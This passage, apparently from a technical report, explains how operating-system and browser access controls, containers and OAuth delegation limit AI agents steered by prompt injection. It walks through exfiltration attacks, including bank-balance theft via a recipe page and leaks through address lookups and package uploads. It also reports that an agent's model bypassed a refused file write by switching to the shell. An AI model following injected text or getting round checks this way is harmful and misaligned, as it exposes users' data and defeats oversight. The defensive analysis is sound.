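Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted limits on programs. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, which they note implies "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". A user ID identifies the account behind a request, which was usually enough when only the account's owner could cause one. But when an email steers an agent into making a request, the user ID cannot identify who wrote the email.

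Desktop systems applied least privilege to users much more than to programs. In the 2000s, researchers who favoured capabilities used Solitaire to illustrate the problem. The game needs to draw in its window, respond to the mouse and perhaps save a file. On the systems of the time, it could also read its player's email and send the contents to anyone. Viruses often didn't need to exploit a programming error, because the user's account already allowed everything they did.

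Hewlett-Packard's research lab tried to fix this with Polaris, an add-on for Windows XP that left Windows and its programs unchanged. Polaris ran each protected program in a separate account with very few permissions. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file to a folder that the restricted account could reach, started Excel there, and synchronized the copy with the original. If the user later chose File Open, Polaris replaced Excel's dialog box with its own and gave Excel access only to the file the user selected. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet, but could not search the disk or add itself to the Startup folder.

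Polaris users did not have to answer security questions, because clicking to choose a file also gave permission to use it. At least 25 people at Hewlett-Packard used the early version from June 2005, mostly without noticing it, and one executive worked for several days before the developers mentioned installing it. But many games and some other programs did not work under Polaris. It also did not restrict network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a competitor. Hewlett-Packard had no plans to sell Polaris.

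Polaris would suit an agent that Ana asks to total a column in a spreadsheet she has just opened. It would not help if she asked the agent to answer last night's email, because she would not have clicked on the files it needs.

### Separate identities for apps

Phones treat each app much as Unix treats a person. Android's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android assigns every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The check that keeps Ben out of Ana's files on a laptop therefore keeps a game out of the mail app's data on a phone. By default, apps cannot interact with each other and have limited access to the system. Android has added further restrictions over the years, such as limiting apps' view of the shared file system since Android 10.

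An agent that runs as an ordinary Android app can at first access little beyond its own files. Once Ana grants it access to her mail account so it can handle her email, an injected message can make the agent misuse the mailbox, as it could on her laptop. But the agent would not also get access to her bank's app, her photos and her programming projects just because she started it.

Android's approach depends on apps having fairly fixed jobs. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an app's developer can choose its permissions in advance, and a reviewer can analyse the code to see whether it needs them. A user can give an agent a task in one sentence and change it in the next, so the agent's developer tends to ask for access broad enough for any task. Separate app identities limit the damage to what the user has connected to the agent, but that may still be a lot on a busy user's phone.

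macOS combines the two models. It keeps Unix user IDs, but it also records each app's consent to use protected data. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* says that apps on macOS 10.15 or later need the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. An app that needs the whole disk must be on a separate list in the system settings, which Macs label Full Disk Access. The part of macOS that enforces these rules is Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), from a website about Macs, dates its present form to 2018 and notes that it also covers command-line tools.

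One part of the Mac's design resembles Polaris. When a user picks a document in an Open dialogue, drags it onto an app or double-clicks it, a separate system service handles the choice and approves access automatically, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026). A programming agent usually gives file paths in commands instead, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it.

### An agent inside a trusted terminal

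Command-line tools have no windows in which to ask for consent, so macOS looks for the app responsible for them. For most tools run in Terminal, the Mac's built-in command window, that app is Terminal. To give one of these tools Full Disk Access, the user therefore has to give it to Terminal, and every other tool that runs there gets it too.

*The curious case of the responsible process*, from Qt, a company that makes tools for building apps, demonstrates this with a small program that requests access to the user's calendar. When the program was started from the Mac's file manager, the request appeared under its own name. When it was started from iTerm, another terminal app, the request appeared under iTerm's name. In *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer was surprised that an app started from a terminal could open files in Documents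 without any prompt. The terminal already had access to that folder.

Suppose Ana gave Terminal Full Disk Access last year so that a backup command could copy her files. She now starts an agent in Terminal, and an email leads it to read a tax return in her Documents folder. For a file in a protected folder, macOS allows the access if

Ana's account may open the file, and the responsible app has consent for the folder

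The first condition holds because Ana's account owns the file, and the second holds because Terminal, the responsible app, has consent. Neither condition involves the agent, and Ana sees no dialogue. She agreed to a backup, but her consent now extends to anyone whose text can steer the agent.

If Terminal had no such consent, macOS would show a dialogue, but it would name Terminal, not the agent. Ana could not allow the backup command and refuse the agent, because her answer would apply to both.

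An agent can instead have its own permissions. *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, another post on Apple's forum, describes an agent built into Xcode, Apple's programming environment. The agent asked for separate access to the Desktop, although Xcode's older Claude assistant could already read files there when the user attached them. The user accidentally refused and could not reverse the decision because the agent was missing from the list in the privacy settings. Apple's software can evidently distinguish an agent from the app that contains it, but users also need a way to see and change what they have granted.

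| System | What it checks | What an agent started by Ana can open |
|---|---|---|
| Windows or Linux, ordinary desktop program | Ana's account | Any file Ana can open |
| macOS, agent in Terminal | Ana's account and, for protected folders, Terminal's consent | Any file Ana can open, if Terminal has Full Disk Access |
| macOS, agent with its own entry | Ana's account and, for protected folders, the agent's consent | Ana's unprotected files, and the folders she has approved for the agent |
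| Android | The app's own user ID and permissions | The app's own files, and whatever Ana or other apps share with it |

Apple is still changing what programs can access on a Mac. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that macOS 27 protects some apps' data folders that earlier versions left open to other programs. Its author noticed the change when Terminal could no longer read Firefox's profile folder. On 18 November 2026, The Eclectic Light Company reported that a test version of macOS 27.3 takes a new approach to Full Disk Access.

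### The agent as an operating system

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a programming agent already does an operating system's job but lacks its internal barriers. The agent shares the machine among several activities, controls their access to files and networks through its tools, and keeps information from one session to the next. Processors run an operating system's kernel at ring 0, their most privileged level, and ordinary programs at a less privileged one. An agent has no less privileged level for text from strangers, so the model's output has the same authority whether it is responding to that text or to the user.

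The title exaggerates if taken literally. The agent is an ordinary process, and the real kernel still stops Ana's agent from opening Ben's files. The comparison applies within Ana's account, where the operating system treats every process as the same user and the agent's own software would have to make any finer distinction.

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in current agents. They found 11 that work in essentially the same way. Another 26 exist but depend on the model following instructions or on a check that the agent can bypass, 14 work differently, and 65 are missing. Most of the missing ones are protections, such as privilege levels and resource limits. The count gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege level, so it measures how little carried over from operating systems rather than how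 dangerous agents are. The researchers judged 84 of the mechanisms by analyzing documentation and design.

The researchers tested 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all running GPT-6.1 Sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which showed whether the agent's software would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model chose its own actions, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. They ran the agents without a person present, in containers, and in several permission modes, including a "bypass" mode that turns off the usual checks.

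The clearest result concerns writing a file outside the project folder. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to do this, but its shell tool wrote to the same place. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had told the model to get around a security check, but it had a task to finish and the shell could do it.

Network access had a similar gap. The built-in tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but a shell command under any of the three agents could reach a machine on the internal network. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, had the same authority as their parents. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. In bypass mode, each agent could rewrite its own settings file.

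The agents also trusted their own saved conversations. When the researchers added a correctly formatted forged entry to one, all three agents loaded it on resuming as if the user had written it, in all eight runs for each agent. Li and colleagues do not consider this an exploit, because the attacker needs write access to the user's files. This reasoning is the account exclusion, and it holds for malware already running as Ana. But in bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex could edit their own saved conversations, so an email that steered such an agent once could get it to plant an instruction that it would later read as Ana's. The researchers did not test this full sequence.

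With only five runs, even a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57%, and the study does not measure how often attacks succeed. The scripted runs avoid this weakness because they show directly whether the software blocks an action.

Li and colleagues judge defences by three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks each access. Nothing should be able to bypass it, the programs it controls should not be able to alter it, and it should be simple enough to verify. Rules written in the agent's prompt fail all three, because a stranger's text enters the same prompt and can override them. A sandbox enforced by the operating system meets all three, but it applies to the whole agent and does not distinguish Ana's request from the email.

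The researchers also examined the models that review an agent's actions in Claude Code and Codex. When they simulated failures such as an empty reply or a lost connection, the reviewers blocked the action every time. But both reviewers read text that the agent supplies, so an attacker who steers the agent can influence what its reviewer sees. The researchers did not try to fool the reviewers into approving something harmful.

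To address these gaps, they propose storing an agent's log where the agent cannot edit it, and linking each logged action to the text that caused it. They also propose that file contents and tool results should never be enough to authorise an action. Both measures would help distinguish Ana's wishes from a stranger's, although tracing an action to its cause is still an open problem.

### The line between websites

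Browsers have a boundary inside the user's account that desktop systems lack. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read pages from its own origin but usually not from others. An origin consists of a scheme (such as https), a host name and a port number, which selects a service on that host. Ana's bank and a recipe site have different host names, so a script on the recipe page cannot read the bank's pages unless the bank allows it.

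The same-origin policy restricts reading more than sending. The recipe page can submit a form to the bank, which made request forgery possible, but it cannot read the bank's reply. If Ana is logged in and her browser attaches the bank's cookie to the request, that reply may contain her balance. Without the policy, any page she opened could read it.

A browser agent can get around this without breaking any rule that applies to scripts. Suppose the recipe page contains an instruction for agents:

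1. The agent reads the recipe page for Ana and follows the instruction.
2. It opens the bank's site, and the browser attaches Ana's cookie.
3. It reads her balance from the page.
4. It opens an address on the attacker's server that includes the balance.

The agent, not a script from the recipe site, read the bank's page. The browser allowed this because it treats the agent as Ana, who may look at her balance and type it into any site she likes. The same-origin policy never had to restrict people, because they don't normally give their bank balance to a recipe site that asks for it.

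The policy also works because the browser can identify where each script came from. Christodorescu and colleagues note that web pages usually load scripts from explicit addresses, and that a site's owner decides which scripts to include. An instruction that an agent finds on a page has neither safeguard.

### Trail of Bits' attacks on browser agents

In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a study of several browsers with built-in agents. It does not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. The study divides the browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each a zone of its own), and the rest of the internet. It classifies attacks by how data moves between these zones.

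| Violation | What moves | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the conversation | A document made the agent say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the conversation | The agent read the user's name on a site where the user was logged in |
| Reverse context in | Data from the conversation changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent opened a link that silently logged the user in to the attacker's account |
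| Context out | Data from the conversation leaves in a request | The agent opened an address that contained the user's name |

The serious attacks combine several of these. Stealing Ana's balance takes an injection, then private data coming in, then a request going out. Trail of Bits carried out an attack of this form and compared it to request forgery, because the agent's requests automatically reused the user's cookies. The agent is a more dangerous deputy in one respect, because it reads the reply and can pass it on, whereas the victim's browser in a request forgery never shows the reply to the attacker's page.

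Restricting an agent to approved sites did not reliably stop the leaks. The testers had the agent request a nonexistent subdomain of Wikipedia with the stolen data as its name. Anyone watching the computer's unencrypted address lookups could then read the data. They also hid data in unusual Google searches, which a website's owner can monitor through Google's reporting tool.

Trail of Bits' simplest recommendation is to give the agent's tools a separate browser session without the user's cookies or history. The agent could then open the bank's site but would see only the login page. This prevents the theft, but the agent also can't do anything useful on sites where Ana has an account unless she logs in again for it. Trail of Bits also suggests narrower tools, such as one that works only with Gmail, and previews of the exact text the model will receive, though it expects users to skip long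 previews.

For the longer term, it proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, and the list would determine which requests the agent may make:

- With no origin on the list, it may make any request.
- With one origin, it may make requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it may make none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

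This would stop the theft at the second step. Once the recipe page is in the conversation, the agent can contact only the recipe site, so it cannot open the bank's. The rule doesn't depend on judging whether a text is malicious, so an attacker cannot talk the agent out of it. But the rule would also prevent the agent from reading a product page at one shop and then checking the price at another, which is the kind of errand people want a browser agent for.

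A less obvious weakness of the rule is that one origin can contain text from many authors. In another of the study's attacks, a stranger sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed instructions in the message and collected contact names and pieces of other conversations. The extended policy would stop the agent from sending these to the attacker's server, but not from sending them in an Instagram message, if it had a tool for that, because the request would go to the one origin on the list.

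### Chrome's limits on sites

In December 2025, Google announced a more permissive version of this idea for Chrome's built-in agent, called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins whose pages the agent may read, and another whose pages it may both read and act on, for instance by clicking and typing. Chrome does not show the model embedded content from origins outside both sets.

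The agent's planner can propose new origins, but a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the user's request. Google keeps web content away from this function so that a hostile page cannot manipulate it directly. If Ana asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could go in the first set and a grocer's site in the second. Her bank is irrelevant to the task, so the gating function should reject it even if the recipe page has taken over the planner.

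Unlike Trail of Bits' rule, this design lets an agent carry information between sites, which makes the shopping trip possible. But safety then depends on the gating function correctly identifying what is relevant, and a hostile recipe can still influence what goes into the basket. The sets also have the same problem with sites that contain many people's text. If Ana asks the agent to answer her webmail, the mail site has to be in the second set. The agent could then take a bank statement from one message and send it to the sender of another without leaving the mail site.

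## Does a separate account or container restore the boundary?

A separate account or container restores a boundary between the agent and whatever the user keeps outside it. It does not protect the files, logins and network connections the user gives the agent from whoever wrote an email the agent reads. Its benefit therefore depends mostly on how much the user shares with the agent.

### Agent accounts on Windows

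In October 2025 Microsoft announced a way for agents on Windows to run under their own accounts instead of their users'. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a preview with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in ordinary programs. The agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights. Ana can share a folder with this account as she would with a relative who uses the same laptop.

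The agent works in an "agent workspace", which in the preview is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can use programs in the background while Ana works, and it sees little of what she is doing. Windows treats the agent much like another user, so Ana may see a warning at shutdown that "Someone else is still using this PC", according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

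Windows can now distinguish the agent from Ana, just as it distinguishes Ben from Ana, so it blocks the agent from opening her private files unless someone has granted access.

But in the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user could withdraw that access only by turning the whole feature off. By December 2025, newer preview builds asked for consent separately for each agent, with options to always allow access, ask every time, or never allow it. In the settings Microsoft describes, each choice covers all six folders, so Ana can't use them to share her music but withhold her documents.

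Most people keep their tax returns and photos in those six folders. Other valuable items, including the browser's saved logins, many access keys, and the Startup folder, are normally elsewhere in the user's profile, and the agent account has no access to them by default. It can open any folder that all users of the computer can open, and use any program installed for all users.

The newer builds also run registered MCP servers inside the agent workspace by default, and Windows prompts the user for approval before an agent can use them. This closes a gap that exists in many programming agents, whose MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

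### Microsoft Execution Containers

An account lasts for years, whereas an agent may need different files for each task. In June 2026 Microsoft previewed a finer control called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), open-source software that runs a program inside a container under a written policy. Microsoft released the first stable version on 7 October 2026, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). It works in three steps:

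1. A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files the program may read, the files it may change, and the network destinations it may contact. The policy can also restrict the clipboard and the display.
2. MXC translates the policy into settings for a container that the operating system can enforce.
3. The program starts in the container, and the system refuses whatever the policy doesn't allow.

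Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the site's files and may read, but not change, the production server's configuration. The container's rules do not depend on the model's reasons, so it should block an edit to the configuration whether the model tries it as a shortcut or because a stranger's email suggested it.

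Unlike the agents that Li and colleagues tested in bypass mode, an agent that runs entirely inside an MXC container can't extend its permissions by rewriting its own settings, unless the policy gives it write access to the policy file.

The person who writes the policy may not be the person it protects. In October, Microsoft promised that companies would "soon" be able to set policies for these containers through Intune, its tool for managing work computers (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*). By 20 November, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) was introducing those policies to administrators. At home, Ana will usually depend on a policy from the agent's developer, who doesn't know which of her files matter.

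MXC's audit mode can help a developer write a policy. It records everything a program tries to use, and the developer can turn the record into a list of permissions. But audit mode switches the sandbox off, so Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) warns that it is only suitable for trusted code. It also suits a program that does the same thing every day better than it suits an agent, whose next task may need files that the recorded task did not. If hostile text steers the agent during the recording, the attacker's actions will succeed, and the permissions they used may end up on the list.

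MXC offers several kinds of isolation under one policy format. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the main ones for Windows.

| Isolation | What separates the agent from the user | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Limits on one program's files and network, within the user's own environment | Stable since October 2026 |
| Session | A different account, with its own desktop, clipboard and input | Experimental in June; on offer in October |
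| Linux container | A Linux environment inside Windows | Experimental in June; on offer in October |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine, which the processor's own hardware helps to isolate | Still experimental in October |
| Cloud PC | A separate computer in a data centre | Available as its own product; MXC support planned |

### Which of these are security boundaries?

Microsoft made its clearest promise about the agent workspace in October 2025, when it said the workspace uses "recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend" under its servicing criteria, which include the boundary between users.

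A separate account changes which attacks count as vulnerabilities because, in the earlier test of what an attacker gains, it adds to P, the actions that a declared boundary should deny. Suppose a hostile email leads Ana's agent to read the logins saved in her browser. This crosses no Windows boundary if the agent runs as Ana, but if it runs under its own account, one user has read another's data without authorisation, and Microsoft would have a flaw to fix. If the email instead leads the agent to read a tax return in Documents, Windows has worked correctly, because Ana shared that folder with the agent.

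The promise dates from an early preview, and Microsoft has already retreated from a similar one about Administrator protection, which also relies on a separate account.

It is less clear whether MXC provides a security boundary. On Windows, its process containers use AppContainer, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a detailed set of personal notes on the project. Microsoft (2023) recognises AppContainer as a security boundary. But in June, Microsoft warned on MXC's project page against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary, partly because some policies MXC generated allowed too much.

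Both statements can be true because AppContainer stops a program from exceeding its permissions, but if MXC grants too many, the program can use them without breaking out of the AppContainer. Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release. Removing a warning is a weaker commitment than declaring a boundary, and the notes still recommend treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents rather than as protection from a determined attacker.

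### Agents that stay in the user's session

Many agents on Windows will not get their own accounts. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a standard design in which a programming agent runs in the user's session. Windows can tag the agent's processes and access tokens, so after an attack an investigator can tell from a log whether Ana or her agent opened a file. An administrator's software could also use the tag to apply stricter rules, but the tag alone does not stop the agent from opening anything.

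In this design, the agent's tool calls and the code it writes can still run in containers. MXC lets a developer put the whole agent or only some of its parts inside a container. If only shell commands run inside the container, an injected instruction can make the agent use its file tools or an MCP server instead. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a model switched tools in a similar way without any attacker.

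Spcnet.it lists GitHub Copilot and Codex among the agents that already support MXC, and Claude Code among those due to add support. Such a list doesn't show how much of each agent runs inside the container.

### File and network limits on macOS and Linux

MXC also runs on macOS and Linux, using tools those systems already have. On Linux it normally uses Bubblewrap, which gives a program its own view of the disk that can leave out unlisted folders entirely. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, which checks a program's requests against a set of rules. Both can confine an agent to one project folder.

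The two differ more on networks. MXC on a Mac rejects rules that name a host, an address or a port, because Seatbelt has no equivalent. A developer can instead block all network access or force all traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that can hold the list of permitted hosts. A program that ignores the proxy then cannot connect to anything. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox software uses the same macOS mechanism and accepts a list of domains, so MXC could probably accept one too.

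In manual mode, Claude Code normally asks before it runs `curl`, a command that fetches web addresses, and the user can forbid `curl` altogether. But Anthropic notes that such a rule matches the command as written, so another program could make the same request. Claude Code's optional sandbox restricts the connection itself, whichever command opens it.

| Set-up | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MXC on Linux | Only the listed folders | Can allow or block particular hosts |
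| MXC on macOS | Only the listed folders | All or nothing, unless the developer adds a proxy with a list |
| Claude Code, manual mode, no sandbox | Asks before file tools leave the project; an approved command can write anywhere the user can | Asks before most requests |
| Claude Code with its sandbox | The operating system also limits shell commands | The sandbox also limits shell commands' connections |

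### Cost and escapes

Stronger isolation adds fairly little computing overhead. According to its documentation, one of MXC's micro-VMs starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory. Ana would hardly notice that delay compared with the time a model takes to reply. The quick start relies on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows, and on Linux the virtual machine boots from scratch every time. The bigger problem is likely to be work that the policy blocks by mistake, such as installing a package from a site that nobody thought to list.

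Microsoft cites language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason to develop micro-VMs. An ordinary process container shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw can let a program out. A micro-VM has its own kernel, so an attacker would have to get through another layer. Escapes have already affected commercial agents. In 2026, Google and Cursor both dealt with injections that got past their products' restrictions.

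MXC's own code is another possible weakness. On the forum Hacker News, one person claimed to have escaped its sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. Another counted about 350,000 lines of code, though at least half of them may be comments and tests. The operating system enforces the policy, but MXC's code translates it, and a mistake in translation can leave the container open. A good access check should be simple enough to verify, which would be difficult with this much code.

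### Ana's laptop under three set-ups

Suppose Ana builds websites, and a stranger emails her about a fault in one of them. She saves the email in the project's folder in Documents and asks her agent to fix the fault. The email contains an injected instruction, and the agent follows it. None of the three set-ups makes the agent less likely to follow the instruction, because each one limits what the agent can do without changing the model.

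In the first set-up, the agent runs under Ana's account without a sandbox. In the second, it has its own Windows account with ordinary internet access, and her six folders are shared with it. In the third, the whole agent runs in a container that holds only this project. The container can connect to the server that runs the model and to a registry, where programmers download software packages.

| What the email can cause | Ana's own account | Agent account, six folders shared | Container with one project |
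|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read tax returns, or delete photos | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read access keys and browser logins elsewhere in her profile | Yes | No | No |
| Act on websites where she is logged in | Yes | No, unless she logs in for the agent | No |
| Add a program to her Startup folder | Yes | No | No |
| Send what it has read to a server of the attacker's choice | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
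| Damage the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave a file that does harm when she runs it | Yes | Yes, in six folders | Yes, in the project |

The agent account makes Ana's online accounts safer, because an attacker who steers the agent through an email can no longer use her bank login or install software under her name. But it does little more than her own account to protect the documents and photos she would most hate to lose. If she chose "Never allow" and shared only the project folder, the second column would look much more like the third, except that the agent could still contact any server.

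The container does best because its policy is narrow, and a broad policy would remove most of that advantage. If Ana gave the container access to all of Documents and the whole internet because one task needed them, an attacker could again use the email to steal her tax returns. A narrow policy is practical for fixing one website because the job is well defined, but answering last night's email would require access to her mailbox, perhaps her calendar, and whichever documents her correspondents ask about.

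### Permitted destinations

The table has "Not directly" for sending data out of the container because a permitted destination can pass it on. A file can reach the attacker if

the agent can read the file, and the attacker can obtain data sent to some permitted destination

Removing either half of the condition prevents the theft. But many useful destinations accept data as well as supply it. The sample policy from Spcnet.it blocks the network except for `registry.npmjs.org`, where JavaScript programmers both download and publish packages. An attacker could put a publishing key for their own account in the email and have the agent upload Ana's code as a package. A rule that names only the host and port does not distinguish that upload from a download.

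Trail of Bits found that data could leave browser agents in similar ways, through address lookups and Google searches. A proxy that inspects each request could allow downloads and refuse uploads, but someone has to write that rule for each service. If Ana's project needs no new packages, it is simpler to leave the registry off the allowlist. The model's server has to stay on the list as long as the whole agent runs inside the container. A developer can remove that server too by keeping the part that talks to the model outside and running only the commands in a container with no network access.

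### Logins for online services

A container controls what happens on Ana's laptop, but much of what she owns is on other companies' computers. CodeReport Global points out that a sandbox cannot control whether a logged-in account may change something at an online service. If the container allows the agent to contact her mail provider and the agent has her login, instructions in an email can cause it to forward a bank statement from her mailbox. The container doesn't block this because the action involves no file on the laptop and the connection goes to an approved host.

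CodeReport Global therefore advises developers to keep access keys out of the container. Anthropic does this for GitHub in Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run in Anthropic's virtual machines. Each virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for its session. When the agent contacts GitHub, a proxy outside the machine adds the user's real credential to the request.

An attacker who steers such an agent through an email can't steal the GitHub credential for later use, but can still have the agent use it during the attack, because the proxy adds the credential to the agent's requests regardless of who prompted them. The proxy is also a deputy, and it is safer than the agent only where it enforces its own rules. Anthropic's proxy refuses to delete branches, which are parallel versions of a project, or to upload anything except a branch. A steered agent can still upload bad code to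 any branch that GitHub's rules allow the user to change.

### Files that Ana later opens or runs

An agent has to hand over its work, and that work can carry an attack out of the container even if the container has no flaws. Suppose the email gets the agent to add one line to the script that builds Ana's website. The line can do little inside the container. But when Ana runs the script in her own terminal the next morning, it runs with all her permissions and sends her access keys to the attacker. Changes to a project's Git settings can have the same effect.

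The six shared folders create more openings of this kind. An agent could plant a library in one of these folders, Downloads, like the one in the Edge installer case. An agent with write access could also replace a shortcut on Ana's desktop with one that starts something else.

The final step counts as Ana's own action in Windows, and a program she runs would normally count as her choice under the account exclusion. But she chose only to run her build script, not to add the stranger's line to it, and she may not know that the agent changed the file.

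Developers can reduce this risk by giving the agent a disposable copy of the project, with read-only access to the scripts and settings that start programs. Ana can then build and test the result in the same container, where malicious code can't access her keys. When she copies the work back, she should treat it like a proposed change from a stranger and read it before running it.

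## What does it change if the agent has its own identity?

If Ana's agent has its own identity, an online service can tell it apart from Ana. The service can then log the two separately, set stricter rules for the agent, and revoke the agent's access without locking Ana out. None of this stops a stranger's email from steering the agent. If the agent has all of Ana's permissions at the service, the email can still lead it to use any of them.

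A separate Windows account gives an agent its own identity on the laptop, but Ana's mail provider can't see which account a program ran under. It receives requests over the internet and has to rely on the login sent with them.

### Impersonation and delegation

Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. The user approves the program, and an authorization server gives it an access token, a piece of data that the program attaches to its requests. A 2020 extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for someone else.

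Under impersonation, the token identifies only Ana, so the service cannot distinguish her requests from the agent's. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both of them. A browser agent that uses Ana's cookies impersonates her in the same sense, although it never exchanges a token.

How much authority a token grants is a separate choice from whether it uses impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token could let the agent only read mail for an hour, and a delegation token could let it do everything Ana can do.

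To get a delegation token, the agent sends the authorization server one token that represents Ana and another that represents itself. The server checks both and decides whether to issue a combined token. If the agent sends only Ana's token, the result can only be impersonation. Ana's token can also list who may act for her, which lets the server refuse other programs that present it.

Once decoded, a token for Ana's mail provider might look like this:

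```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-7@example.com" }
}
```

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorization server that issued the token |
| `aud` | The service that should accept it |
| `exp` | When it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026) |
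| `sub` | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `scope` | What the token permits |
| `act` | Who is acting for that person |

Authorization servers typically sign their tokens, so the agent can't remove its own name or add a permission without making the token invalid.

### What the mail provider can do with both names

Suppose a stranger's email gets the agent to forward a bank statement from Ana's mailbox. Under impersonation, the provider's log would show that Ana forwarded it. With the token above, the log can show that agent-7 forwarded it for Ana. She could then list everything else the agent sent that week, although she still couldn't tell from the log which email caused the agent to forward the statement.

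The provider can also apply different rules to Ana and the agent. For example, it could let Ana write to anyone but hold the agent's messages to new recipients until she confirms them. Without the `act` entry, it would have to hold Ana's own messages to new recipients too.

If Ana stops trusting the agent, the provider can reject tokens that name agent-7 while her phone and laptop stay logged in. But a token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Ana's original token may leave the agent's token working. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and one example token in the standard lasts 60 seconds.

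Ordinary OAuth already offers some of this. A token can include a client identifier for the program that requested it, which is how many services let users disconnect a single app. But the identifier may identify only the product Ana uses, and she might run three agents built on the same product.

A company can also give an agent its own login and leave the user out entirely.

| What the service receives | What its log can show | Whose permissions it can check |
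|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | Ana | Ana's |
| A token naming Ana and her agent | The agent, acting for Ana | Both |
| The agent's own login | The agent | The agent's |

The last arrangement suits an agent that doesn't act for a particular user, such as one that checks a company's servers overnight. If the same agent takes requests from many employees, it has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, because the service can't check the permissions of the employee who asked.

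Delegation, like a separate Windows account, lets a provider declare a boundary between the agent and Ana. A flaw that lets the agent exceed its own limits could then count as a vulnerability.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules on tokens

An agent often reaches a service through an MCP server, which adds another party that handles tokens. Suppose Ana's agent connects to a remote MCP server that reads her calendar. In the simplest design, the server would take whatever token the agent sends and forward it to the calendar service.

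The protocol forbids this, which it calls token passthrough. An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for that server, and it needs a separate token to call another service. One reason is that the calendar service's log would otherwise attribute the server's requests to the wrong party. Another is that a client could bypass any checks the MCP server has, such as a request limit, by using the same token directly with the calendar service.

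According to *Delegation Without Trust*, the July 2026 version of the protocol requires each token to be tied to a particular server, so a malicious server can't reuse Ana's token at another one. The protocol still doesn't require permissions to shrink when one agent hands work to another, and it doesn't record the hand-over.

The protocol's security guidance also warns of a confused deputy, but a different one from an agent that obeys an email. It concerns an MCP server that acts as a go-between for many client programs and uses a single client identifier of its own at some other service. The attack works as follows:

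1. Ana connects to the service through the MCP server and approves it. The service leaves a cookie in her browser that records the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client program with the MCP server, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends Ana a link.
3. Ana clicks the link. The service recognises the MCP server's identifier and her cookie, so it skips the approval page.
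4. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use Ana's account through the server.

The service correctly treats the MCP server as approved by Ana, but she has never approved the attacker's program. The protocol therefore requires such a server to ask for her consent to each new client before contacting the service. This attack does not involve a language model, and the consent rule does not protect against an injected email.

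Many servers don't follow the rules. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, in which over 40% offered their tools without any login. Some of those may provide only public information and need no login. But the researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each handled logins.

### Proposals for agent identity

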